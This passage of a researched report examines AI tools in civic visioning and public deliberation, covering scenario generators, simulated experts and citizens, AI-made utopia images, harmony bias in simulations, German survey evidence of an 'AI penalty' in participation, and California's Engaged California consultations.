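| Digital health services for older people | 44 | 77% | 69% |
| Preventing bad outcomes in healthcare | 28 | 82% | 100% |

The scenarios usually gave people something to talk about. They did best on new ideas when clinical staff started from a gloomy prediction and proposed a specific remedy, though that trial produced only 11 scenarios. The researchers changed the tool, the topics and the participants between trials, so it is hard to say why that trial did better. Nobody read human-written scenarios for comparison.

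Participants noticed that the stories were too optimistic, especially about technology. Ferrer i Picó and colleagues added a setting to adjust the optimism, with mixed results. A town that wants to imagine life with less technology would have to counteract this tendency every time it used the tool.

### Variety by design

Asking a language model for more scenarios does not guarantee more variety, because models tend to repeat the same ideas. Polyscene instead uses a planning program that follows explicit rules, with no language model. An analyst describes the present as a list of facts, then lists the events that could change them and the conditions for each event. In the Shell example, one rule is that an embargo can continue only while the cartel is united.

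The program searches for every distinct outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events, and returns one chain of events for each. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar futures.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested it on relations among six countries. The countries form 15 pairs, each of which can be at war or not, giving 32,768 possible combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program found eight reachable futures. Five of the 15 pairs were at war in at least one of these futures. Three wars broke out among the six countries over the next five years, and all three appeared in the set. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

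These results are impressive, but the researchers wrote the rules after the events had happened. Even careful people may then choose rules that make those events possible. A fairer test would be to publish a set of scenarios now and compare them with what has happened by 2031.

A more basic limit for drafting visions is that the program only combines things the analyst has listed, so its scenarios would never include a river clean enough to swim in unless someone had listed the river. It could still be useful after residents have named their hopes. If they want affordable homes, protected fields and low taxes, the program could list which combinations the town can reach within ten decisions, and residents could write the stories themselves. They would then have to deal with conflicts between their hopes that a language model can gloss over.

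### Forty citizens and five simulated experts

Even a varied and consistent scenario may be one that nobody is willing to live in. Yuille, Broad and colleagues (2026), in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies*, looked for a future for British energy use that people would accept. They recruited 40 people by lot, who met 36 times over two years to discuss how they heat their homes, travel, shop and eat. After each round of discussion, the researchers calculated how the members' choices would affect energy use and brought the results back for members to revise.

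The panel's final scenario cuts energy demand by 37 per cent between 2025 and 2050. Eighty-four per cent of members supported a cut of at least that size, while the rest thought it went too far. Their support came with conditions. For example, 64 per cent backed an end to new gas boilers by 2035 and another 25 per cent could live with it, but members wanted cheaper electricity and help with the upfront costs. They supported higher taxes on large cars and frequent flying but strongly opposed a tax on meat.

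None of this work required a language model. Trained facilitators led the discussions, and conventional energy models provided the calculations. Such models calculate the consequences of a choice but don't generate text or goals.

*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a single AI system playing five experts who develop scenarios for Germany's energy system up to 2050. Each simulated expert gives a position and reasons on every item, the experts question one another, and the system records a consensus. This could quickly reveal contradictions in a scenario. But the consensus isn't agreement between independent experts, because one system produces every position, and none of the simulated experts would have to replace a boiler or otherwise live with the changes.

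The conditions are the most valuable part of the British result because they show a government what it must do to keep people's support. A model could have predicted many of them, since worries about cost are common, but its predictions could not have committed anyone to accepting the change once the government met the conditions.

Even so, few towns can run 36 meetings. The British members also lived within 90 minutes of Manchester, and people who have studied energy for two years no longer think exactly as their neighbours do. A town with less time could ask a model for a list of likely conditions and have a smaller panel correct it.

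### AI-made pictures of utopia

Some workshops use AI to make pictures of a future instead of stories. *When happy accidents spark creativity* (Epstein, Schroeder and Newman, 2022) describes one such event, held at the MIT Media Lab in October 2021. More than 64 people worked mostly in pairs, combined two subjects such as oceans and relationships, and wrote 32 short visions of utopia on paper leaves. The researchers then fed the visions into an early image generator and interviewed ten of the writers months later.

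Most of the ten got new ideas from the pictures, usually because the generator got something wrong. One writer had imagined public places with a view of the ocean. The picture showed people on a beach with no ocean, which made the writer think about how much public spaces depend on relationships. Another had imagined a vertical garden full of pumps and tubes, but preferred the wall of natural-looking rock in the picture. Three people found their pictures too abstract to be useful.

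The researchers interviewed only people who still remembered their vision, which probably favoured those who had enjoyed the exercise. They also warned that more realistic image generators would make fewer of the mistakes that had prompted new ideas.

Josie Chambers, who teaches at Utrecht University, had a more discouraging experience with later tools. *AI images for dreaming or ghosting?* describes an exercise in which her students choose a new technology and make one utopian and one dystopian picture of 2060. One utopia showed maize growing in water, to be made into fuel. Chambers recognised the idea because her father had worked on making fuel from maize in Illinois in the 1970s. Another showed a boy absorbing knowledge from books that circled his head, much like an 1890s French illustration of a school in the year 2000.

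Nearly a quarter of the pictures contained no recognisable people. 85 per cent of the rest showed only white people, even though the class had discussed this bias. The dystopian pictures often showed the same scenes as the others, but with bad weather and broken machines.

The next year, Chambers changed the method. Students read her account of the problem, threw their first pictures into a virtual bin, and worked out the wider consequences of their technology before making new pictures. Some results were more nuanced, but once the new pictures appeared, students again started writing stories to explain them instead of using them to illustrate a future they had thought through.

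Chambers had no class that drew by hand, so it is unclear how much of the repetition came from AI. Students of technology and innovation might well have drawn glowing machines without it. The change in their stories is better evidence against the tool, because their ideas were more developed before they used it. This change also suggests that thinking first may protect people's ideas less if a polished picture then replaces them.

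At the Media Lab, the written vision stayed on its leaf, and the writer could compare it with the picture. A town could also publish residents' words beside any image, with their note on what the image gets wrong. In a note on one of Chambers's utopias, residents might ask who lives there and who cleans the machines.

### Six hundred and forty simulated Koreans

AI can also simulate citizens' deliberation about a future. A language model plays several citizens, each with a written description called a persona, as they discuss a question. Officials could read the discussion as a preview of what the public would think. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether such a preview would be reliable.

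The researchers used 640 personas of South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona privately chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions that real people had answered in national surveys. They then put the personas into rooms of six, usually with three on each side. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds and could see the whole discussion so far.

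The private answers already differed greatly from the public's. All the personas played by the main model preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental leave payments, compared with 61 per cent of real respondents. The average error across demographic groups was 29 percentage points. The model did no better than chance at predicting which groups would be more supportive. It was right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with ten ties.

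Adding age, sex, education and region to the personas reduced the average error from 41 points to 30. A full life story makes a simulated citizen more convincing to read, but adding one left the error at 31 points.

In the discussions, personas gave reasons, responded to one another and often changed sides. To test whether they were persuading each other, the researchers repeated the exercise with each persona seeing only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six models tested, the groups ended up with nearly the same split on average as in the original discussions. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore didn't depend on what other personas said.

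The last test used a real case, a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens who met for three days to discuss whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues created simulated panel members from 498 real survey records and ran the process with each of the six models. The table shows the share in favour of building among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Six simulated panels |
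|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After reading about both sides | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31% to 49% |

The real panel recommended building the reactors, but all six simulations ended with a majority against, so a government that had used any of them as a preview would have prepared for the wrong recommendation. This happened even though every model correctly stated the real outcome when asked about it directly.

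The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the simulated members had only five facts about the people they represented, and their discussion had no experts or moderators. Better personas might reduce the error. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes a method that builds personas from opinions instead of demographics. The method sorts the survey answers of real assembly members into five clusters and turns each cluster into a set of values for one simulated citizen. This gives the model more relevant information, but it leaves out people with unusual combinations of views and requires a real assembly first.

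### The bias towards harmony

A simulation can also misrepresent the mood of a discussion. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* compares recorded human chats with chats among simulated people played by eight models. The simulated chats were more positive, their consecutive messages were more alike, and their first topics lasted longer. In one example, a simulated person mentions a park, and the others keep adding related ideas, such as picnics and relaxing, instead of suggesting somewhere else.

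The jobs in the models' imaginary societies also did not match those of the world's workers. Professionals, such as engineers and teachers, are about 10 per cent of the world's workers but made up 27 to 62 per cent of the roles the models invented. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations, such as labourers, are 40 per cent of the world's workers but made up at most 6 per cent of the roles.

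One likely cause is the text that models learn from. In a large collection of books, professionals accounted for 52 per cent of mentions of occupations, and farm and elementary workers for less than 2 per cent. The positive tone probably comes partly from later training, since the researchers found that the human preference data used for such training favour cheerful answers.

The human chats came from two existing collections, not from public meetings, so the study does not show how large the bias would be in a dispute about housing. The software also measured tone from wording, so it can rate a polite objection as positive. But public meetings are usually less harmonious than casual chats, so the gap there could well be larger.

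This combination of errors is particularly bad when drafting a vision. A planner who simulates a town meeting may get a room of teachers and engineers who warmly develop the first idea mentioned. A farmer who wants to keep the fields may be missing. If the planner adds one, the model may still make the farmer too agreeable.

### Finding objections and claiming consent

Jang and colleagues conclude that simulated deliberation should not replace a real public but may help find arguments. Over three rounds, the number of distinct reasons their personas gave nearly doubled, and most personas gave reasons for both sides. Before publishing a draft vision, a town could ask a model to simulate residents in many different situations, including jobs that models tend to leave out, and to give each resident's strongest objection.

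Mistakes that would be serious in an opinion poll matter less when drafters use a model to find objections to a draft. If the model invents an objection that no resident holds, the drafters lose a few minutes. If it finds a real one, such as that the last bus leaves before the hospital's late shift ends, they can check the timetable and ask the hospital's staff, regardless of how many simulated residents raised it.

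However, the drafters must not treat a lack of objections as a good sign, because a simulation biased towards harmony may miss the anger that would matter most. Nobody has yet shown that simulated arguments cover the ones real people make, and Jang and colleagues could not test this because their surveys recorded opinions without reasons. An assembly could test it cheaply. The organisers would run a simulation beforehand, seal the list of objections, and later count how many of the members' own objections were on it and note whose were missing.

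Even a perfect prediction of a town's vote is not consent, because the residents have not voted. They could not attach conditions to their support, as the British panel did, or change their minds after hearing the result.

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a community without its participation. The people affected should help choose the scenarios, the behaviour the model imitates and the outcomes it measures. They should also receive the results in plain language, with an account of what the model cannot capture, and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation before the results inform policy.

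These conditions are sensible for a large simulation that will guide spending, but too demanding for a planner who wants to take an hour to look for weak points in a draft. They also weaken the case for simulating living people, because a town that can bring the affected residents together to design a simulation can usually ask them the question directly.

Testing with real people need not be expensive either. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) note the growing interest in "synthetic audiences" and recommend trying out consultation materials on people instead. They asked 200 online participants to imagine living in a city that planned to redesign a street. Half read about the project in text and pictures, and half received the same facts in an immersive video. The video group remembered more, but also gave more positive feedback on the project.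 A council would want to know that before choosing a format, since an attractive presentation could win a plan more support than its merits justify. The participants didn't live on the street, so their answers could help improve the materials but couldn't stand in for residents' approval of the project.

No such test is possible with people not yet born. Assembly members who speak for future residents will be guessing as much as a model would, but other members can ask them for their reasons.

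## Surveys on who takes part and who accepts the result

Unlike simulated residents, real ones can decline an invitation to take part, and most do. Only 186 of the 8,000 people invited to Finland's energy assembly volunteered, and they did so before learning that it would use AI. A survey experiment in Germany suggests that some of these volunteers would have declined if they had known about the AI.

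### The AI penalty

For *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 adults from an online panel in February 2025, with quotas to match the German population in age, gender, region and education. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

Each respondent read about six tasks, which the researchers drew at random from a list of twelve:

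| Type of task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Selecting a balanced group of participants; identifying topics |
| Information and arguments | Summarising contributions; highlighting key arguments; mapping arguments and areas of agreement; combining opinions |
| Moderation | Checking facts; flagging disruptive behaviour; analysing tone |
| Facilitation | Adding game-like features; translating; presenting opposing perspectives |

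AI did the task in three of the six descriptions and people did it in the other three, with otherwise nearly identical wording. For example, either "AI tools" or "human moderators" would summarise contributions to give participants an overview. After each description, respondents rated on a seven-point scale how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated five statements about quality, such as whether the process would be fair and whether people like them would struggle to be heard.

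| | Task done by people | Task done by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Would be interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected quality above the midpoint of the scale | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the "AI penalty". For every 100 people interested in the human version, about 84 would be interested in the AI version. On the seven-point scales, the average drop was 0.30 for interest and 0.29 for quality. These drops are small compared with the differences among respondents, but the estimates are precise enough that the drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

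People were especially reluctant to let AI handle information and arguments, as it did in Bowling Green and Tokyo. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same. None of the tasks was writing a group statement, so the survey doesn't directly measure how people would react to a vision drafted by AI. The closest task was combining opinions, which was among those people preferred to leave to humans.

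The researchers asked the 761 people who had shown little or no interest in at least one AI version why. Forty-five per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as their reason, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with people.

Two features of the design may make the penalty look larger than it would be in practice. Respondents saw AI and human versions side by side, which draws attention to the difference, whereas a real invitation describes only one process. They also had no option in which AI did the first sort and people checked it. A town with 6,000 messages may not be able to pay staff to read them all, so its residents may be choosing between AI and a process that leaves most messages unread.

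### The deliberative divide

The size of the penalty depended on what people thought of AI. The table shows how much each attitude changed the effect of AI. Negative numbers mean a larger penalty.

| One point higher on the scale for | Interest in taking part | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing AI as a risk to society | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Seeing AI as a benefit to society | +0.07 | +0.10 |
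| Believing AI can have human traits, such as humour or morals | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Using AI often | +0.03 | 0.00 |

The penalty on interest almost disappears (−0.30 + 0.26 = −0.04) for someone two points less worried than average about AI's risks and average in other ways, and nearly doubles to −0.56 for someone two points more worried. Attitudes to technology in general made no detectable difference, so the penalty does not simply reflect a dislike of technology.

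Jungherr and Rauchfleisch fear a new "deliberative divide", in which people who distrust AI withdraw from public discussions that use it. This matters even if the penalty is modest. In Finland, 186 people volunteered for an assembly of 54. If knowing about the AI had reduced that number by the same proportion as in Germany, 157 would have volunteered, which is still plenty. But the missing 29 would mostly have been people who distrust AI, and organisers who balance the final group by age, gender and education would not notice their absence. Organisers could correct for this by asking volunteers how they feel about AI and including the answer in the second lottery, as long as enough sceptics volunteer.

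Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say this divide cuts across education and social background, but that seems doubtful because attitudes to AI are not spread evenly. In TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), 55 per cent of Californians were more concerned than excited about future AI, and 33 per cent were excited. Attitudes differed most by gender, and the most concerned groups included older women and older people without a college education. If Germany is similar, the penalty would deter more people from some groups that consultations may already struggle to reach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch say they don't know how these attitudes are distributed across society.

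It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the experiment in another country, and the penalty could well differ where people are more enthusiastic about AI. It may also shrink as AI becomes more familiar, though the survey provides only limited support for this. The penalty would be only 0.12 smaller, less than half of the total, even for someone whose use of AI was four points above average. Later polls cover AI in general, not its use in public discussions. Americans in CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

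### Why participants can be satisfied anyway

People who have taken part in projects that use AI, such as We the People, usually rate them highly. This is compatible with the German result, partly because people who stay away don't fill in the questionnaire at the end.

Suppose 100 residents would join a consultation run by people, but 16 of them drop out when they hear that AI will be involved. If 90 per cent of the remaining 84 are satisfied, the town can truthfully report 90 per cent satisfaction. If the town also counted the 16, and all of them were unhappy with the process, the figure would be 76 per cent.

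Experience with AI may also change people's minds. Members of the Finnish assembly worked with an AI tool for days and were less afraid of AI afterwards, whereas the German respondents only read a sentence or two about a tool they had never used. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that using AI might make people more supportive, but point out that most people must decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience. The Habermas Machine experiments could not show how many people would have stayed away, because most participants were paid to take part.

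Finally, participants might have been just as satisfied without AI. Testing this requires a comparison group, which is possible even in a large project. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes a discussion of the state's future among more than 700 Californians, whom the organisers selected to be representative. One control group watched the video briefing but did not join the discussion, and another did neither. Comparing the participants with the first group shows what the discussion added, and comparing the two control groups shows the effect of the briefing. Comparing the participants with a further group that had the same discussion with AI summaries would show what AI added.

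The best test of the penalty would use real invitations. Organisers would tell half the invitees that AI will sort people's contributions and the other half that staff will, then run both processes as promised. One assembly would be too small. With 4,000 letters of each kind, the Finnish response rate and the German penalty, about 93 people would accept the staff version and 78 the AI version, and a gap of 15 could easily be due to chance. Organisers would need to pool the results from about six assemblies of that size.

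### Engaged California

California has run online consultations since early 2025 through a programme called Engaged California, using AI to help analyse the comments. The first was for people affected by the January 2025 wildfires in Los Angeles. Participants rated ten topics and later discussed and voted on 19 possible actions. Their top five included burying power lines and upgrading water systems.

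Accounts of how many people took part differ. Lukensmeyer writes that tens of thousands joined the first phase, but Engaged California's *What we heard* puts the total at just over 900. The lower figure is more believable because it is the state's own. California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* reports that it invited more than 3,000 people, who cast 3,977 votes on the 19 actions. That averages about 209 votes per action, which is useful feedback but a small basis for calling the result "community-wide agreement".

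The programme offered its information in eight languages, counting traditional and simplified Chinese separately. Residents could comment in their own language, but according to Lukensmeyer, nobody translated the comments. If someone wrote in Armenian that the evacuation alerts had come too late, most neighbours couldn't read it. Officials did have help from AI. According to Government Technology, the programme's staff can ask a language model which themes are emerging, and it helps them categorise comments for the final report. Inclusion is a stronger reason to use AI to translate residents' comments for one another than to sort them for the government.

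Lukensmeyer reports that people without reliable internet access or digital skills were also underrepresented, even though the organisers tried printed materials, phone calls and community centres with internet access. Participants were not paid. *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California* (Weinberg, 2025) credits the pilot with "reasonable success" in reaching diverse residents but gives no breakdown to support that. It recommends stipends, help getting online, and some random selection of participants. These proposals are sensible, though Weinberg is not an outside evaluator. Carnegie California, where Weinberg is a scholar, helps the state develop the programme, and Weinberg and the programme's director wrote an opinion article in its favour in the Miami Herald.

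In May 2026, the state opened the programme to all residents for a consultation on AI, and more than 2,700 took part, according to Engaged California. That is roughly one Californian in 14,000. Anyone could answer the opening questions online. For the live discussions that followed, the state planned to choose a smaller group that would reflect California's workforce, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). But it would choose them from people who had already signed up, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. Balancing the group by occupation cannot add people who never visited the website. A group that reflects the workforce also leaves out retired people, including many of the older women who worry most about AI.

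The deliberative divide would be especially damaging in this consultation, because people who avoid AI tools would be missing from a discussion about AI. Some sceptics clearly did take part. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the three themes with the most support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use. The topic may have attracted more sceptics than the AI tools put off. Nobody can tell whether the consultation overstated or understated public concern without knowing how participants' attitudes compare with those of other Californians.

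### New voices or more from the same people

A large consultation can be less representative than a small one, though supporters of AI often cite the number of participants as evidence of inclusion. Suppose 40 per cent of a town's residents are tenants. Its last public meeting drew 100 people, 20 of them tenants. An online consultation with AI then draws 2,000 people, 300 of them tenants. Fifteen times as many tenants have spoken, which is a gain if the town is looking for problems it has overlooked. But their share has fallen from 20 to 15 per cent, so they have less influence on any result that depends on counting votes or comments.

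Weinberg lists several ways AI could help more people take part, including automatic captions, sign-language interpretation, and software that alerts organisers when a group of participants is falling silent. The article describes the early evidence on such tools as mixed. None of the projects in Bowling Green, Tokyo or California has published data showing whether AI brought in people who would otherwise have stayed silent.

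That data would not be difficult to collect. Organisers could ask participants whether they had been to a public meeting or written to an official in the past two years. If nearly all of them had, the technology would mainly give active residents another way to speak. Organisers could also count how many comments the most active tenth of participants wrote, and compare participants' age, income, housing and first language with census figures. To test whether AI brings in new people, a city could offer AI translation and voice messages in a random half of its neighbourhoods, publicise the process equally everywhere, and compare how many new people joined in each half.

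California has started to collect data on who takes part. The 2026 online tool asks for age, gender, race and ethnicity, according to Route Fifty's *California's 'digital democracy' initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy* (2026). A bill, AB 2103, would require the programme to report participants' demographics and how it found them, according to a California Legislature analysis. Those figures would show which groups are missing, but not whether they are missing because of AI.

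Surveys about willingness cannot replace such records. In the German experiment, income, education and having young children at home made no detectable difference to people's interest in taking part, and people with full-time jobs were slightly more interested than others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that a lack of time or money matters only when people have to turn up. For example, a parent may be very interested in taking part but have no childcare on the day.

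### Accepting a result and having good reason to

Even if the participants perfectly represent the public, everyone else may not accept the result. Fort Collins, Colorado, offered a rare test of this when an assembly of twenty residents chosen by lot spent 30 hours deciding what to do with 165 acres of public land where a stadium had stood. The assembly recommended a mixture of uses. Campaigners gathered enough signatures to put a rival plan on the ballot, so the city council added the assembly's plan, and voters backed the assembly's. Weinberg reports that AI helped the city analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute, apparently this one.

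People could vote for the plan simply because they wanted what it offered, so Lukensmeyer goes too far in treating the vote as a referendum on deliberative democracy itself. Legitimacy depends more on whether the people who lost thought the process had been fair, which a survey could have measured.

Even the losers' answers would only show whether they accept the result, not whether they have good reason to. People can distrust a good process or trust a bad one, as they did in the experiment with a map that showed them a false majority. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch want organisers to address public perceptions of AI so that fewer people stay away. This makes sense where the perceptions are wrong, but Weinberg points out that people have good grounds for distrusting a summary they cannot check. Reassuring them would raise acceptance without making the summary more accurate.

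In the German survey, respondents who believed that AI could have a sense of humour or a conscience had a smaller penalty. A city might therefore attract more people by giving its software a friendly name and a face, without representing them any better than before.

Surveys can come closer to measuring good reasons if they ask about things residents can judge. If a town let participants check how the tool had classified their comments, as Weinberg proposes, it could count the errors they reported. People know best what they meant, so these reports would be evidence about the tool as well as their mood. The town could then compare error rates for Armenian and English comments.
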